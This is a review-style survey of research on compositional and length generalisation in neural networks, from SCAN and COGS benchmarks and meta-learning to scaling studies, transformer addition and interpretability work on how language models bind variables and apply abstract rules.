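Hybrid systems soon solved SCAN. In *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines* (2020), a network operates a symbolic machine that stores and manipulates sequences on a stack. In the paper's comparison, a network that learned to use a differentiable stack, a soft version adjustable by gradient descent, did no better than other networks. The only earlier method in the comparison to reach 100% on every SCAN split used program synthesis and search.

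Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine for Systematic Generalization*, tried to achieve the same reliability with less knowledge of the particular task. Their system has three parts:

- A perception network turns each piece of the input into a symbol. Given a handwritten sum, it might produce 2 + 3 × 9.
- A parser, also guided by a network, arranges the symbols in a tree, here with 3 × 9 below the plus sign.
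- A small program attached to each symbol computes its value from the values below it, giving first 27 and then 29.

The training data contain only inputs and final answers, so the system has to work out the symbols, trees and programs. If its best guess gives the wrong answer, it searches through small changes to all three until it finds a version that gives the right answer or runs out of steps. Each successful version becomes a training example for all three parts. Once trained, the system parses greedily, without this search, and executes the programs exactly.

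Li and colleagues report 100% on SCAN and on PCFG, a benchmark from *Compositionality decomposed* in which the system carries out operations such as reversing a list of symbols. They also report beating the previous best result on handwritten arithmetic by 23%. They attribute this to two properties built into the system. Writing f for the translation from commands to actions, the first property, equivariance, is

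f(swap(x)) = swap′(f(x)).

If swap exchanges the words "jump" and "run", and swap′ exchanges the actions JUMP and RUN, then a system that can translate "run twice" can also translate "jump twice". The second property, compositionality, is

f(x₁ ∘ x₂) = f(x₁) ∘′ f(x₂),

where ∘ combines two pieces of a command and ∘′ combines their translations. It lets the system extend what it has learned to longer commands.

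Li and colleagues prove that their system can fit any finite set of examples with only four basic operations, but the proof builds a lookup table, which does not generalise to new examples. The system's perfect scores depend on its assumptions that sentences are trees, that each symbol has one program, and that those programs may use a supplied set of operations, including recursion. A grammar with just this kind of structure generates every SCAN command, but English is less regular. Kim and Linzen point out that "Emma donated the book to the museum" is fine but "Emma donated the museum the book" is not, although "gave" works in both. A system that always treated the two verbs as interchangeable would get this wrong. COGS leaves out such exceptions, so a system loses no marks there for generalising too freely.

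### Changing the training settings

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, suspected that the standard networks had failed partly because researchers had copied their settings from machine translation. One of these settings was early stopping. Kim and Linzen had ended training once performance on ordinary held-back sentences levelled off near its maximum, although accuracy on new combinations was still rising. When Csordás and colleagues switched off early stopping in Kim and Linzen's code, the transformer's score rose from 35% to 65%. With further changes, including to the scale of the vectors that represent words and positions, it reached 81%.

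Another setting was how a transformer represents word order. The usual method at the time gave each position its own vector, so a network trained on sequences of up to 22 actions was never trained on position 23. The network also tended to learn that sequences end at certain positions. Csordás and colleagues instead encoded the distance between two positions, which is the same wherever the pair occurs in the sequence. They also tried using the same weights in every layer, so that an operation learned in one layer is available in the others.

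With these two changes, a transformer trained on SCAN commands of up to 26 actions executed all longer commands correctly. With shared weights but the old position vectors, its accuracy was 21%. On PCFG, the best settings raised accuracy from 50% to 85% for longer inputs and from 72% to 96% for new combinations.

The improved transformer still scored only 20% on SCAN's original length split, which limits training examples to 22 actions. Csordás and colleagues explain that this limit removes some combinations from training, such as "around" with "twice" joined to "opposite" with "thrice". Such combinations make up 80% of the test. The score equals the share of the remaining commands, which are only longer than those in training. This suggests, though it does not prove, that the network had learned to handle length but not the missing combinations.

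The 81% on COGS also needs qualifying, because the 18 lexical types make up 86% of the test, so a network could reach 81% while failing every structural sentence. COGS has no separate set of new combinations for comparing settings, so Csordás and colleagues had to compare them on the test sentences, which they acknowledge risks fitting the settings to the test. Even so, Kim and Linzen had interpreted their results to mean that higher accuracy would require a stronger bias towards structure than transformers have, but training the same transformer for longer recovered nearly half of the missing accuracy.

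### Training on many languages

Lake and Baroni (2023) tried to teach composition as a skill. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), uses a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters. They trained it on 100,000 episodes, each with its own artificial language defined by a randomly generated grammar. In each episode, the network receives up to 14 study examples, but never the grammar, and must answer up to 10 new queries in the same language. Because word meanings change between episodes, the network can't rely on memorising them and has to learn how to work them out from the examples and combine them. After training, its weights stay fixed, and it learns each new language only from the study examples in its input.

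Lake and Baroni gave people and the network the same test language. In one version, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" makes the colour before it appear three times, so "dax fep" is red red red. "Blicket" puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it, so "wif blicket dax" is green red green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue green red green.

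The 25 participants, recruited online, learned the words in stages and could see the study examples on screen while answering. They gave the exact answer 80.7% of the time overall, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any in the study examples. In about a quarter of their errors, they translated each word into a single colour, as if "fep" were a colour too. Another common mistake was to keep the colours in the order of the words when "kiki" should have reversed them.

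When Lake and Baroni sampled answers from the network in proportion to the probabilities it assigned them, 82.4% were right overall and 77.8% were right on the longer queries. The network also made both of the common human mistakes. This match with people is less remarkable than it looks, because Lake and Baroni trained for it. They replaced the correct answer with a mistake of the kind people make in a fifth of the training queries, a proportion they chose to fit the human score. A symbolic model programmed with the same mistakes predicted people's answers on this test about equally well.

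The network's most probable answers are a better measure of how well it can compose. Lake and Baroni report that all of these were correct in the best of ten training runs, and that the average over the ten was 92.9%. When they trained the same kind of transformer on only the 14 study examples, it got nothing right. They also tested GPT-4, OpenAI's newest language model at the time, which scored 58% when the examples ran from shortest to longest but 14% when they came in random order.

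To apply MLC to SCAN, Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of some words between episodes. "Jump" might mean WALK in one episode and RUN in the next, while words like "twice" kept their meanings. Ten study examples in each episode showed the current meanings. For the final test, they restored the normal meanings and, on the "add jump" split, included "jump" on its own among the study examples. For COGS, they similarly shuffled meanings among nouns and within certain classes of verbs. The table compares the error rates with those of the same type of transformer trained in the ordinary way.

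| Test | Error after ordinary training | Error after MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "add jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |
| COGS, 18 lexical types | 6.08% | 0.87% |

The shuffling teaches the network the equivariance that Li and colleagues built into their system. In both cases the designers decide which words are interchangeable, but with MLC that knowledge enters only through the training data. This is direct evidence against the claim that this kind of systematicity requires a special architecture. The improvement on COGS is smaller because ordinary training, if run long enough, already gets about 94% of the lexical cases right.

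MLC failed tests of productivity, with 100% error on SCAN's length split and on the three structural types in COGS. It did produce longer answers successfully in the human experiment, but those answers were only longer than the study examples in that episode, not longer than answers the network had practised in other episodes.

### The dispute over MLC

Woydt and colleagues, who maintain that Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge remains unmet, re-examined the trained network and its test episodes. Lake and Baroni had set aside 200 validation episodes whose grammars did not occur in training. Woydt and colleagues compared episodes by the operations their three function words perform, ignoring the names of the words. They found that 179 of the 200 episodes used a combination of three operations that had also occurred in training. The network could therefore have memorised these combinations and learned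 only to match the words in each new episode to them.

Woydt and colleagues also ran the network ten times on every query. It was right only 41% of the time in the worst episode, and 52% and 54% of the time in the next two. In the worst episode, a word meaning "twice" appears in only one study example, alongside a word meaning "thrice" whose meaning is clear from other examples. The network often treated the first word as if it, too, meant "thrice". In another episode, Woydt and colleagues added their own queries and found that the network grouped the words differently in sentences of the same form depending on the colours involved. Such behaviour is hard to reconcile with a rule that applies to any instance.

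Their first finding is weaker than it sounds, because the network still has to infer from a few examples which familiar pattern a new word follows, and then apply that pattern to words whose meanings are also new. In their supplement, Lake and Baroni also report a test for memorisation, using 130 new episodes built around 26 rules that had never occurred in training, even under another name. The network applied these rules correctly more than 99% of the time, which is difficult to explain if it had only memorised whole rules. But the new rules were built from the same elements and had the same maximum length as those in training, so the test does not show that the network can learn rules of a different form.

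The low scores in particular episodes are more damaging to the claim of human-like systematicity, but they are the three worst results out of 200, and Lake and Baroni report an average of about 95% over all the validation episodes. If Woydt and colleagues used the version trained partly on human-like mistakes, some errors would also be expected. But the mistakes in its training were one-for-one translations and swapped arguments, neither of which turns "twice" into "thrice". Nobody tested people on these episodes, so it is unclear how much better they would have done.

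The two sides agree more about the method's limits than about what to call it. Lake and Baroni say that MLC does not automatically handle forms of generalisation it has not practised, and that it works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the sentences in it are new. They add that it cannot produce new output symbols and that they have not tested it on the full complexity of natural language. Their supplement includes another failure on an unpractised form of generalisation. People usually assume that a new word has a new meaning, but relax this assumption when they see counterexamples. They followed it in 68% of their answers, while the network, which had not practised relaxing it, followed it in 98%.

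The result for an AI system depends on whether its designers can anticipate the kind of combination it will need. If they can, they can generate training examples of it, and a small transformer will become highly, though not perfectly, reliable. As a remedy, Woydt and colleagues propose training systems to check and correct the rules they have inferred, and they cite reasoning models as progress in that direction.

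### A hybrid that had to learn to reason

The perfect scores of the Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine might suggest that a network will generalise compositionally once it has symbols to work with. In *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, Shahid and Rothe (2026) tested a version of this idea on pictures of number puzzles such as Sudoku. To solve these, a system must first ground its symbols, which means connecting each image of a digit with the symbol it stands for. The paper examined whether a system that had learned to do this could then solve new kinds of puzzle.

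Both systems use a form of logic in which statements such as "this cell holds a 7" have truth values between 0 and 1. The conjunction of two statements with values a and b has the value max(0, a + b − 1), so values of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.7. Because such formulas change smoothly, gradient descent can train a network to satisfy logical rules. The baseline system learned to go from the picture to the finished solution in one step. The iterative system repeatedly adjusted its estimates for the cells to fit the rules, and its training penalised wrong estimates at every step. Both recognised about 95% of the digits they had trained on.

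| What was new in the test | Baseline | Iterative system |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 5 to 9, after training on 0 to 4 | 8% | 62% |
| Arithmetic rules, after training on Sudoku's rule that digits must differ | 22% | 52% |
| Hard puzzles that need longer chains of deduction | 4% | 36% |

The first of these results is odd, because neither system could name the new digits. Shahid and Rothe explain that the iterative system still represented different digits by clearly different vectors, which was enough to apply the rule that no two digits in a row may match. They also trained a version that received the correct symbols instead of pictures. It solved an average of 8 fewer puzzles out of 50 than the full iterative system, and they suggest that working from uncertain images made the full system's reasoning more robust.

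Shahid and Rothe conclude that reasoning does not emerge from grounding and needs its own training objective. Their comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the objective, because the successful system also had a reasoning loop, while the baseline had to answer in one step. Each test also had only about 50 puzzles, in a simple visual domain. The experiment does show that a logical component does not guarantee compositional generalisation by itself. In the Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine, an interpreter executes the programs exactly, so the system does not have to learn that part of the task. In Shahid and Rothe's systems, networks learn to judge whether each statement is true, and even the better system failed on nearly two thirds of the hard puzzles.

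## Experiments that vary training data, network size and sequence length

SCAN and COGS have fixed training sets, so they are of little use for testing what happens when a network trains on many more combinations or has many more weights. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) varied both in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*.

### More combinations and larger networks

Each task family has M modules, and each task combines K of them. For a fixed K, the number of tasks grows roughly as M to the power K. There are 560 ways to choose 3 modules out of 16 and 4,960 ways to choose 3 out of 32, so doubling the number of modules gives almost nine times as many combinations.

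In the main family, each module is a matrix of weights Θₖ, and each task is a small neural network made by adding up the chosen matrices:

f(x) = Ω ReLU(Σ zₖ Θₖ x).

Here x is a list of input numbers, the sum runs over the chosen modules, and zₖ is a number from 0.5 to 1 that sets how strongly module k contributes. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a final matrix that all tasks share. The network under test is a multilayer perceptron, the kind Marcus criticised. It receives x and a description of the task and must produce f(x), but has no built-in component for each module. Its score is R², which is 1 if its answers are exactly right and 0 if they are no better than always giving the average answer.

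Scores on held-out tasks rose as the task families grew, even when Redhardt and colleagues held out 99% or more of the tasks. One per cent of a large family still contains many training tasks. The number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the family. Given enough data, larger networks also did better, even though they have more room to memorise their training tasks. Redhardt and colleagues found the same pattern in a second family, where the network had to learn how an agent should move around a grid to satisfy a combination of preferences.

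The form of the task description made little difference to a network that was large enough. These are the scores for 16 modules with 3 in each task:

| What the network receives as its description of the task | R² on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| The list of module strengths | 1.00 |
| The list after a fixed orthogonal matrix has mixed its entries | 1.00 |
| An instruction in words that names the modules | 1.00 |
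| The list after an invertible neural network has transformed it | 0.95 |
| The list after a highly nonlinear shuffling function | 0.98 |
| Examples of the task's inputs and outputs | 0.97 |

The choice of training tasks mattered much more. If a module never appeared in training, the network generally failed on tasks that contained it. It also did badly when the modules fell into groups that training never mixed. The training data then fit several different answers to the mixed tasks, as it does when training sums never pair a negative number with a non-negative one. The score did not suffer when a few modules were very common in training, but it fell noticeably when a few were rare.

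Redhardt and colleagues also proved that, for any number of modules M and any permitted error ε, some multilayer perceptron with on the order of 1/√ε + M neurons computes every task in the family to within ε. The proof assumes that the inputs and module weights stay within fixed bounds and that the strengths add up to at most 1. Doubling the number of modules at most doubles this bound on the number of neurons, while the number of three-module tasks grows roughly eightfold or more. Making the permitted error 100 times smaller multiplies the first term by ten.

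It is not known whether gradient descent is guaranteed to find this solution. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that training favours simple solutions, and that the compact solution is much simpler than memorising a separate answer for every task. However, the training loss measures only how well a network fits the tasks it trains on. If there are few of these, memorising them may be simpler than learning how modules combine, which would explain why small families gave poor results.

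### More images of the same combinations

In Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, adding training data also added combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separated the number of combinations from the number of examples. Their images vary in two labelled attributes, such as colour and shape, each with n possible values. In training, each value appears with only k values of the other attribute. With four colours, four shapes and k = 2, the network trains on 8 of the 16 combinations and must then name the colour and shape in images of the other 8. Images of the same combination also differ in unlabelled ways, such as position and orientation, so the researchers could add images without adding combinations.

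When trained from scratch with n = 3 and k = 2, ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, was almost always right on the combinations it had trained on. But its accuracy at recognising handwritten digits fell by around 78% when the digits came in new colours. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one attribute fell much less, by 3 to 17%.

Uselis and colleagues then set k to 1 and increased the number of training images fourfold. Accuracy on new combinations remained 60 to 80% lower than on familiar ones. This result was almost inevitable, because with k = 1 every red object might be a square and every square red. A network that uses colour to predict shape would then get every training label right, and adding more such images would not correct it.

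Networks did improve when they trained on more combinations. Those that trained on fewer than 10% of the combinations did no better than chance on the rest. With 25 to 75%, they scored 60 to 80%, and with more than 75% they exceeded 90% on most datasets. These scores are somewhat inflated, because Uselis and colleagues kept whichever version of each network did best on the test images. Even so, with ten colours and ten shapes, a network would need to train on more than 75 of the 100 combinations to reach the top range, far more than the child who learns "skip" needs.

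The networks that generalised well had formed additive representations. A network's representation of an image is the vector from which its last layer computes the answer. It is additive if the vector for a red square is the sum of a vector for red and a vector for square. Lippl and Stachenfeld's conjunction-wise additivity is a similar property of a model's answers. In both cases, three familiar combinations can determine a fourth.

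Uselis and colleagues proved that training on two combinations per value can be enough for a simple linear classifier to recognise all the others. One per value is too few, because the red square alone gives only the sum of the vectors for red and square, with no way to separate them. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 combinations would let the classifier recognise all of the remaining 80, provided that the 20 link every colour and shape into one connected set, a condition that Redhardt and colleagues' unmixed modules violated.

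The proof assumes that the representation is already additive, even for combinations absent from training, and that the vectors for different values are sufficiently independent. ResNet-50 came close to additivity only after training on more than 75% of the combinations. The figure of two therefore applies to a classifier on top of a good representation, and learning that representation took many more combinations.

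Pretraining on very many images might provide it. Uselis and colleagues tested versions of DINO, which learns from unlabelled images, and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. They estimated the vector for each value from two combinations and used these vectors to classify the remaining combinations. In every dataset, the best model exceeded 90% on at least one attribute, but no model was perfect throughout. CLIP was better with colour, and DINOv2 with shape, scale and orientation. When the researchers instead trained small classifiers on the models' representations, all the pretrained models beat the ResNet-50 trained from scratch, and all improved as the classifiers' training covered more combinations.

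Large datasets may still leave out many combinations. Uselis and colleagues counted adjective-noun pairs in LAION-400M, a widely used set of captioned images, and found that most possible pairs never occurred. Phrases such as "melted apple" were rare or absent.

### A contrary result from COGITAO

In *COGITAO*, Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2026) found almost no compositional generalisation, and larger networks did not help. Their networks receive an instruction such as "move up, then rotate" and a grid of coloured cells containing two objects, and must produce the transformed grid. In one experiment, a network is trained on moving objects up, rotating them by 90 degrees and mirroring them, both alone and in pairs, but moving up and rotating appear together only in the test. Four similar experiments use other transformations.

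The researchers trained four transformer designs with about a million parameters each on 100,000 examples per experiment. On average, the designs produced 17% to 81% of the grids correctly for instructions they had practised, but none got more than 0.1% right for the held-out pair. The researchers tried a million examples with only one design, and it made no difference. Citing Redhardt and colleagues, they also compared networks with 1, 5 and 25 million parameters and found no improvement on new combinations.

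| | Redhardt and colleagues | Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Up to 32 modules in a family | Three transformations in an experiment |
| Combinations in training | Hundreds or thousands in the larger families | A handful |
| How parts combine | By addition, in any order | One after another, often with the order affecting the result |
| What the researchers increased | The number of combinations and the size of the network | The number of examples of the same combinations and the size of the network |
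| Score | R², which gives credit for near misses | Share of grids with every cell right |

The small number of combinations seems to explain most of the clash. Three transformations form only six ordered pairs of different transformations, so a network can learn each pair as a separate instruction without working out what its parts contribute. A million examples of these instructions, like extra images of red squares, add no new combinations. In the run with a million examples, 73% of the network's output grids for the held-out pair exactly matched the correct output for one of the instructions it had trained on, although this share was much lower in runs with fewer examples.

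The strict scoring explains less of the difference. In these longer runs, the network got more than 90% of all cells right on the held-out pair, but most cells are background, and it got only 29 to 46% of object cells right. The order of operations may also matter, since a network must compute an intermediate result to rotate an object and then move it, whereas Redhardt and colleagues' modules are added together.

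In a control experiment by Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues, where all three transformations were movements in different directions, the same design got 30 to 51% of the held-out pairs right. This makes it hard to accept as a general claim their explanation that the failures come from a structural inability of the architecture. Training on several hundred of the 784 ordered pairs that COGITAO's 28 transformations allow would be a good test of whether more combinations would remove the failure.

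### Numbers longer than those in training

Training data cannot cover every sequence length the way it might cover every colour, because it has to stop at some maximum. Addition is a cleaner test of length than SCAN's length split, because the same rule works for numbers of any length, whereas the SCAN split also withheld some combinations of words.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained small transformers on addition in the usual notation. On problems five or more tokens longer than those in training, the networks did no better than chance. The notation is awkward for a transformer because carries move from right to left but the network writes from left to right, so it must work out every carry before writing the first digit. It must also find which digits to add together, and the distance between them changes with the length of the numbers.

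Both difficulties have simple remedies. If the network writes the answer backwards, each new digit depends only on two input digits and the carry from the previous step. If a letter marks each digit's place, the network can find the digits to add by matching letters instead of calculating positions. With such index hints, 54 + 37 becomes a5b4 + a3b7, and the reversed answer is b1a9.

Index hints alone were enough for networks to add longer random numbers than those in training, since such sums rarely contain long chains of carries. On sums like 381 + 619, where the carry runs through every digit, only networks that wrote the answer backwards succeeded on longer numbers. Most of these added 50-digit numbers perfectly after training on numbers of up to just over 40 digits. When Zhou and colleagues changed the training data so that long chains of carries were as common as short ones, networks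 that wrote the answer in the normal order also handled longer sums.

A position encoding, which tells a transformer where each token stands, can have an equally large effect. *Position as Probability* (2025) compares published results on addition:

- Abacus embeddings, which encode each digit's place within its own number, allowed a network trained on 20-digit numbers to get 97.9% of 100-digit sums right.
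- FIRE, which learns how much the distance between two tokens should matter, reached 99% on 100-digit sums after training on 40 digits, with the help of index hints.
- RoPE, which rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position, fell to 0% on the same test, even with index hints.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) mentions evidence that RoPE, which is common in large language models, may impair generalisation to longer inputs.

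A network can sometimes extend its own training data instead. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), a transformer trained on 2 million sums written with their digits reversed, using numbers of up to 16 digits. It then answered 50,000 sums that were one digit longer, trained on its own answers, and repeated the process for each further digit. By the end it added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, without a special position encoding or index hints. The researchers set this schedule, so the network only had to generalise by one digit at a time.

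These methods show that a transformer can learn an addition procedure that works on numbers much longer than those in its training data, but in most of them the designers built knowledge of addition into the data or the architecture. A place-value encoding, for example, may not help with a task where nobody knows which parts of the input correspond to each other.

### Which algorithms carry over

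Zhou and colleagues proposed a more general explanation, the RASP-L conjecture. RASP is a programming language in which every operation corresponds to something a transformer can compute. In their restricted version, RASP-L, each line needs at most one transformer layer. Programs cannot contain loops, and they can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one but cannot do other arithmetic on positions.

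According to the conjecture, a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths. For instance, counting from one number to another has a short program, which adds 1 to the last number written and stops at the endpoint. Networks trained on counts of up to 60 numbers produced counts of 150 almost perfectly. Networks also generalised to longer lists when sorting, and when copying lists in which every symbol was different. They failed to copy longer lists made up of two repeated symbols, because the last symbol copied no longer identified a single position in the list.

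The conjecture also predicts when written intermediate steps will help. Parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s, can be solved naturally by updating a running answer after each symbol, but RASP-L cannot express this loop in one pass. When networks wrote down the running answer at each step, with index hints, all those trained on strings of up to 40 symbols had perfect accuracy on strings of 50. By contrast, finding the most common symbol in a list already has a short program. When Zhou and colleagues had networks write intermediate steps for this task that looked natural to people but had no short program of their own, accuracy on the final answer fell.

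One weakness is that nobody has a practical way to find the shortest program for a task, so a researcher who cannot write a short one may have missed it. Zhou and colleagues also say they cannot predict how far a network will generalise. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) doubts that a short program makes a task easy to learn, because a large transformer starts training with a chaotic mixture of computations.

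Later researchers formalised the conjecture by replacing RASP-L with C-RASP, a language whose programs count how many earlier positions have some property and compare the totals. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, consider this the most predictive account, but they describe two problems with it. No algorithm can calculate how long the training examples must be for C-RASP programs in general. The theory also seems to fail on a version of parity in which strings contain at most k copies of the symbol to be counted. A C-RASP program exists for every k, yet in experiments transformers do not generalise to longer strings even when k is only 50.

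For two restricted forms of C-RASP, they proved that a number of training examples exponential in the size of the program is enough, where the previous bound had been doubly exponential. The program for limited parity grows with k, so its bound is exponential in k. The program for checking only whether a string contains more than k copies is much shorter, and its bound grows only as a power of k. In their experiments, transformers generalised much better on tasks of this second kind. This fits the theory, although an upper bound does not prove that limited parity needs exponentially many examples.

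Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared C-RASP and six other theories with the performance of trained transformers. No theory explained all the results. Predictions that a task would be hard were right much more often than predictions that it would be easy, since training may never find a solution even when one exists. Parity, for example, lies in TC0, so the circuit bound permits a transformer to solve it in one pass, but the transformers in the study could not even fit their training examples.

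C-RASP also wrongly predicted that transformers would struggle with a task called k-hop induction. In this task, a network finds an earlier occurrence of a symbol, reads the symbol that followed it, and repeats the process with that symbol, for k steps in total. C-RASP cannot do this efficiently because its counts weight all earlier positions equally, while real attention can single out a position by its content. Small transformers learned the task and handled longer inputs. Altabaa and colleagues also found that different tasks needed different position encodings, and that pretrained language models behaved differently from small transformers trained from scratch. A theory of large models would therefore have to account for their training data as well as their architecture.

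## Evidence from inside trained networks

A system can pass a behavioural test without using the ability the test was meant to measure. Vegner and colleagues give an example from animal psychology, in which experimenters showed animals two red shapes and asked them to choose the matching pair from two options, such as two blue shapes or a red shape and a blue one. Success seemed to show a grasp of "same" and "different", but some animals were only responding to how varied the items were. Researchers can go beyond such tests with a trained network because they can record and alter every value inside it.

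### Reading activations and changing them

A network's activations are the values its units take while it processes an input. In a transformer, each layer holds a vector of activations for every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read some feature from such a vector, h, by computing a score

w · h + b,

where training on labelled examples sets w and b. To find out whether a network keeps track of grammatical subjects, for example, a researcher could record the vector for "hedgehog" in many sentences, train a probe on half of them to separate subjects from objects, and test it on the other half. High accuracy would show that the vectors contain information that distinguishes the two. The network might still make no use of it, and the probe might have picked up something that usually accompanies subjects, such as being early in the sentence.

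Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. The researcher runs the network on one input, saves an activation, and inserts it at the same place when running the network on another input. If the activation carries the feature in question, the output should change in a way the researcher can predict. A related test, ablation, removes a component to see whether performance suffers. Both methods give evidence about causes, but only for the prompts and components tested. A component that matters in one task may have no effect in another.

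### Tensor products

Before anyone could look for symbol-like structure in a network, someone had to work out what it might look like there. Smolensky's tensor products, published in 1990, were an early and influential answer. They represent a sentence by giving a vector to each role, such as the lover and the loved, and a vector to each filler, such as John and the girl. Take these values:

- lover: r₁ = (1, 1)
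- loved: r₂ = (1, −1)
- John: j = (2, 1)
- the girl: g = (0, 3)

Binding a filler to a role means multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role. John as the lover gives a matrix with rows (2, 2) and (1, 1), and the girl as the loved gives one with rows (0, 0) and (3, −3). Their sum, a matrix T with rows (2, 2) and (4, −2), represents "John loves the girl".

Multiplying each row of T by r₁, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives 2 + 2 = 4 for the first row and 4 − 2 = 2 for the second. Dividing by r₁ · r₁, which is 2, gives (2, 1), the vector for John, the lover. The same procedure with r₂ gives (0, 6), and then (0, 3), the vector for the girl. Neither result contains any of the other filler because r₁ · r₂ = 0. If the role vectors overlapped, each result would include some of the other person's vector unless the procedure corrected for the overlap.

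"The girl loves John" gives a different matrix, with rows (2, −2) and (4, 2), even though it is built from the same four vectors. Adding the two fillers would give (2, 4) for both sentences. Tensor products therefore provide what Fodor and Pylyshyn said connectionist networks lacked, since each part makes the same contribution wherever it occurs. But they grow quickly. With 100 numbers per filler and per role, a sentence takes 10,000 numbers, and placing that sentence inside another takes a million.

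Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that John is not present in such a matrix. A written formula contains a symbol for John that a program can act on, but no particular number in T stands for John. They argued that a part that is not present cannot cause anything. Activation patching can test this objection. If researchers can change the part of a vector that stands for one filler, and the network then behaves as though only that filler had changed, the part does have effects of its own.

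McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2019), in *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations*, looked for tensor product structure in recurrent networks that were not designed to have it. They fitted tensor products to the vectors in which the networks stored sequences of digits, and the fit was close enough that the networks' own decoders could use the fitted vectors in place of the originals. But for four models trained on natural sentences, a plain sum of word vectors, with no roles, fitted almost as well as tensor products did. The networks formed roles when their task was to reproduce a sequence in order, which requires some record of position.

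### How language models bind

Suppose a language model reads that Alice's home is the capital of France and Bob's is the capital of Thailand. It has to keep track of which country belongs to which person. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that the models they studied do so by adding the same kind of tag, which they call a binding ID, to a person and to that person's country. In their account, the activations for country a in pair k have the form

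f(a) + b(k),

where f(a) represents the country and b(k) the tag, and the people's activations have the same form with vectors of their own. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag matches his.

Addition is enough here because a transformer keeps separate vectors for France and Thailand. If it added everything into one vector, "France with the first tag and Thailand with the second" would give the same result as the reverse, and the transformer would need something like Smolensky's multiplication to tell them apart.

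To test the account, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 samples. They then added this difference to the activations for the first country and subtracted it from those for the second, which should swap the tags but leave the countries alone. The model, LLaMA with 30 billion parameters, ought then to place Alice in Bangkok. These are the shares of answers that still matched the original text:

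| Change to the activations | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Swap both, using random vectors of the same length | 97% | 100% |

The fourth row is the most convincing, because two changes that each ruin the answers cancel out when made together. The tags are also fairly general. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags in a version with three people with tags from other tasks. Tags from a task about fruit gave 80% accuracy and tags from one about coloured shapes gave 71%, but tags from a fifth task gave only 47%. Guessing would give 33%. Every sufficiently large model in the two families they studied used this mechanism, but they also found a question-answering task in which the model bound its entities in another way.

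These tests used only two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested models on lists of up to 20 groups, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam". Models do mark groups by their place in the list, but for groups in the middle the marker becomes blurred and often leads to a neighbouring group. In a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the marker accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour for middle groups. Models compensate by using the word in the question to find its partner directly, and by using a pointer to the answer word itself. A formula that combined all three mechanisms predicted the Gemma model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A sharp place marker alone scored 0.44, worse than assuming that all groups were equally likely. The same mixture appeared in nine models with up to 72 billion parameters.

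Language models evidently learn something that works like a variable, and patching shows that it causes their answers. But it is less dependable than a variable in a computer program, which stays just as distinct when it is the tenth of twenty.

### Abstract rules

Binding a country to a person still leaves open whether a model can apply a rule to arbitrary items, which Marcus considered the essential test. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same patterns as his infant study. Their prompts contained two complete examples of an ABA or ABB pattern, made of random English tokens, and a third example with its last item missing. Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, completed 95% of them correctly. Yang and colleagues found that it did so in three stages, each carried out by a different group of attention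 heads:

- In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the items within each example and mark the third one as a repeat of the first (A) or of the second (B).
- In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the marks in the complete examples to predict whether the missing item is an A or a B.
- In later layers, retrieval heads find the word that fills this role in the unfinished example, and the model outputs it.

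The patching experiment tested whether heads represent a word's role in the pattern or only the word itself. "Cat dog cat" follows the first pattern and "dog cat cat" the second, but both end in "cat". Moving a head's output at the last word from one prompt to the other should therefore do nothing if that output represents only the word. If it represents the role, the model should shift towards the answer that the other pattern requires, and this happened for a small number of heads. When Yang and colleagues removed the most important heads of any of the three types, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Removing the least important heads from the same layers had a comparable effect only when almost all of them were gone.

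The roles were not perfectly abstract, because the heads' outputs still carried some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why an argument's content affects how well language models, like people, judge its logic. The evidence comes from one model and one very simple task, with only 20 prompts in the main patching experiment, and does not show that Llama uses these heads when it writes a proof.

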